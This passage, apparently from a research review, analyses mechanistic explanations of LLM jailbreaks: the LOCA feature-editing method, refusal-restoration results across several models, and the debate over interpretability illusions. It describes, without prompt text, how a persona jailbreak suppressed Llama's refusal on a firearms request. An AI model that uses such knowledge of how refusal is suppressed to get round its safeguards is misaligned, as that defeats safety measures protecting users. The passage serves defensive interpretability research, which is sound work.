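The token matching looks crude, but it seems to matter surprisingly little, since LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the request tokens at random. They suggest that most tokens in the plain request may carry similar safety information, so a value from any of them would work. This makes a patch at a request token harder to interpret as a counterfactual. The patch roughly gives the token a typical value from a harmful request. It does not restore the value the token would have had without the jailbreak, because most of the jailbreak's tokens have no such value. Patches at the post-instruction tokens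 can still be interpreted as counterfactuals.

### How many changes restore refusal

LOCA made Llama-3.1 8B refuse after about six changes on average in its best case, and six to eight across the early layers. The other models needed somewhat more.

| Model | Where refusal returned | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
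| Gemma-3 27B | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |

Kumar and Ahuja adapted the methods of Lee, Breck and Arditi and of Yeo and colleagues to the same task, and both methods often failed to restore refusal after 20 changes. They average the slope over all tokens and choose all the changes at once. In Gemma-2, versions of LOCA with these limitations also did worse. Choosing changes one at a time and token by token therefore helps. The earlier methods' failures are not evidence that the researchers had found the wrong features, since neither group designed its method to find short explanations of single jailbreaks.

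Kumar and Ahuja found 225 eligible pairs for Llama and 438 for Gemma-3, and tested 140 of the Gemma-3 pairs. The caption to their main results mentions 50 jailbreak requests, so it is unclear how many pairs the Llama average covers. The mixture of jailbreaks is also uneven, because types that succeed more often contribute more pairs.

A larger limitation is that LOCA counts refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches the first token of the original refusal. Kazei's experiments showed how often a model can open like a refusal and then answer, so this measure could overstate success. Kumar and Ahuja also checked complete answers, using a classifier to judge whether 50 Llama responses still gave harmful help. LOCA again beat the other methods at every layer. But they ran this check after all 20 changes, so it does not show that six were enough to prevent a harmful answer.

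The measure also fails when the harmful answer and the refusal begin with the same word. The gap is then small from the start, so LOCA has almost nothing to correct. This happened in 10.0% of the successful jailbreaks of Llama and 5.5% of those of Gemma-2. A few types of jailbreak account for many of these cases, so researchers can predict where LOCA will be unreliable.

LOCA needed fewer changes in later layers, but success there is less informative because copying a few features may do little more than copy the first word of the answer. The results from Llama's early layers are more interesting.

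### Which tokens and features LOCA changed

In Llama's early layers, most of the tokens that LOCA selected belonged to the request. By layer 15, it mostly selected post-instruction tokens and punctuation within the request. This fits a process in which the model moves information from the words of the request to the punctuation and post-instruction tokens that follow. Hu and colleagues' tracing suggests a similar movement towards later tokens in deeper layers. If information moves this way, a restoration test could fail at the post-instruction tokens of an early layer even if the refusal direction is a true mediator in later layers.

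Kumar and Ahuja describe one explanation in detail. It concerns a persona-style jailbreak that made Llama answer a request about obtaining illegal firearms. At layer 11, two changes were enough:

- The first raised a feature by 1.50 at the template token that labels the assistant's turn. This feature is normally active after harmful requests. The gap between the two prompts was 0.77 after this change, and the model still did not refuse.
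- The second lowered a feature by 1.48 at a punctuation mark in the request. This feature is most active after harmless requests to write code. The gap fell to 0.04 and refusal returned.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak worked in two ways, by suppressing a harm-related feature and by making the request resemble a harmless coding task. If so, restoring the harm feature alone would leave the jailbreak working. However, they do not report the result of reversing only the second effect. That might have been enough to restore refusal, in which case the harm feature would be less important than its top ranking suggests.

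For the same jailbreak at layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, and the list was quite different. Three lowered features associated with harmless or generic text, and another lowered one linked to newsletters and website logins. The last change, which restored refusal, *raised* a feature that is normally active on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted this feature. They found early-layer explanations slow to read and easy to misread, and attribute much of the difficulty to the autoencoders.

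### Could an edit open a path the model does not use?

A change that restores refusal might work through a mechanism that played no part in the jailbreak. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along one direction can change a model's output as intended even when that direction does not carry the relevant information in a normal run.

The problem can arise when a direction combines two unrelated parts, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected and dormant. The disconnected part differs between the prompts, but the later layers ignore it. The dormant part affects the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching copies over the difference in the disconnected part, which also moves the dormant part because the direction joins the two.

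Their example is a tiny network with three internal numbers, which can be relabelled as an invented jailbreak. Let the strength of refusal be

2 × (dormant number) + (working number),

while the disconnected number has no effect. The jailbreak lowers the disconnected and working numbers from 4 to 0 and leaves the dormant number at 0.

| | Disconnected | Dormant | Working | Strength of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
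| Plain prompt | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Jailbroken prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbroken, patched along the working number | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Jailbroken, patched along the mixed direction | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The mixed direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The plain prompt's projection onto it is 4/√2 and the jailbroken prompt's is 0, so the patch adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0).

The patch restores refusal to full strength through the dormant number, which the jailbreak never changed, while the working number stays at 0. A researcher who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak had worked by lowering the projection onto the mixed direction.

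Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. They used optimisation to find a direction inside one feed-forward block that, when patched, pushed the model towards the wrong name, removing 46.7% of its preference for the right one. But copying the block's *entire* internal activation made that preference slightly stronger, so the block as a whole apparently wasn't carrying the information. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

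### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Their main argument is that the proposed test can reject a direction that everyone agrees is genuine. In the example above, patching along the working number (0, 0, 1) is plainly the right explanation. Yet part of that direction also has no effect on the output, because raising the working number by 2 and lowering the dormant number by 1 leaves refusal unchanged. Taking out everything the output ignores turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder adds

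(4 × 0.2) × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16),

which gives a refusal strength of 2 × 0.32 + 0.16 = 0.8. The genuine direction keeps only 20% of its effect and so fails the test.

The 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If a researcher scales it back to length one, as the restoration formula requires, patching along it restores the full strength of 4. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would make the result even worse, but this arithmetic contradicts that. The test can't separate the genuine direction from the mixed one in this network, with or without rescaling. With rescaling, the mixed direction also scores 4, because its remainder points the same way. Without it, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, since rotating the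 three numbers can make the mixed direction the genuine one. They argue that this would not work as neatly in a real model, where the rotation would have to mix separate components.

Wu and colleagues add that such geometry is normal. The activations that real prompts produce occupy only part of the available space, and there is no reason to expect that part to exclude every direction the later layers ignore. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching along the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. In their own work on another model, they often change about 85% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the preference, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

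Both groups accept that an edit can use a path that is inactive in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example as a discovery about the network's structure, which seems reasonable if the aim is to learn what a model could compute. Explaining a jailbreak is a narrower aim. It requires identifying what stopped the model from refusing on that occasion, and a path that is active only when a researcher edits the activations can't have done that.

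### How exposed the refusal direction is

Makelov and colleagues' strongest examples come from inside feed-forward blocks. The refusal direction is in the residual stream, where they consider the problem less likely. Everything that earlier layers add at a given token passes through the stream, so no signal at that token can bypass the edit. They also found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that left all the later components unaffected. The direction they found when they searched there reversed the model's preference on average and kept most of its effect after the same kind of removal.

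Researchers usually find the refusal direction with a difference-in-means, which gives it further protection. Anything with the same average on harmful and harmless prompts cancels out, so a component that is dormant across both sets can't be part of the result. Directions found by optimisation, such as those of Wollschläger and colleagues, lack this protection because the search can add any component that helps to change the output.

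But a restoration test compares a plain prompt with a jailbroken one, and a component that differs between harmful and harmless prompts may not differ between these two. Recognised harm is the obvious candidate for such a component. In the earlier two-dimensional example, raising the projection to its plain-prompt value pushed recognised harm above its plain-prompt value, even when the jailbreak had not changed it. A restoration test could therefore succeed by changing a component that the jailbreak had not affected.

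One check is to copy the whole activation from the refused prompt at the same layer and tokens. If that fails to restore refusal but copying the refusal direction alone succeeds, the direction is probably working through an unusual path. Researchers can also measure the activation along the harmfulness direction before and after restoration to see whether it rises above its plain-prompt value. Patching the two directions separately would be better still, because each could return to its own plain-prompt value.

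LOCA has some of the same protection, since it also edits the residual stream and only changes features that differ between the two prompts. But it searches a very large number of features for the ones that most affect the output, and a single feature may combine several things. The final change at layer 3, which caused refusal by raising a feature linked to harmless questions, could be a path of this kind. The feature could equally be badly labelled, as Kumar and Ahuja suppose.

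### Many features and one projection

Kumar and Ahuja present local explanations as an alternative to a single account of all jailbreaks. Both kinds of explanation could hold if different early features all influence the same later projection onto the refusal direction. Lee, Breck and Arditi selected their features because they raise activity along that direction, and Yeo and colleagues found that features for separate kinds of harm feed into a shared set of refusal features. One jailbreak might suppress a feature for violence and another might strengthen a feature for coding tasks, and both could end refusal by lowering the projection in the middle layers.

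The firearms example could fit this account too. The first change, to a feature for harmful requests, might raise the projection directly. The second change was made at an earlier token, but attention heads in later layers could carry its effect to the post-instruction tokens. Kumar and Ahuja do not report how either change affected the projection, so the two parts of the explanation could be independent mechanisms or two causes of a single fall in the projection.

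An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by making LOCA's changes while holding the projection onto the refusal direction at its jailbroken value in later layers. If refusal no longer returned, the features would have been acting through the refusal direction. If it still returned, they would have been acting in some other way, and the single account would be wrong for that jailbreak. *Question, Then Affirm* ran a similar test by removing the refusal component from its edit, which then rarely restored refusal. This result favours the single account, but it comes from a small set of reworded requests in one model.

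Different lists of features would also not be enough evidence that jailbreaks differ. LOCA gave two quite different lists for the *same* jailbreak at layers 3 and 11, so some variation comes from the choice of layer. Kumar and Ahuja do not compare the features chosen for different types of jailbreak, and their detailed example is a single case. If such a comparison found different features in early layers but the same fall in projection in later ones, the global account would correctly describe the last steps before refusal but explain little about how each jailbreak reaches them. A defender could then protect the projection against many attacks at once, but would need the local explanations to repair what each attack exploits.
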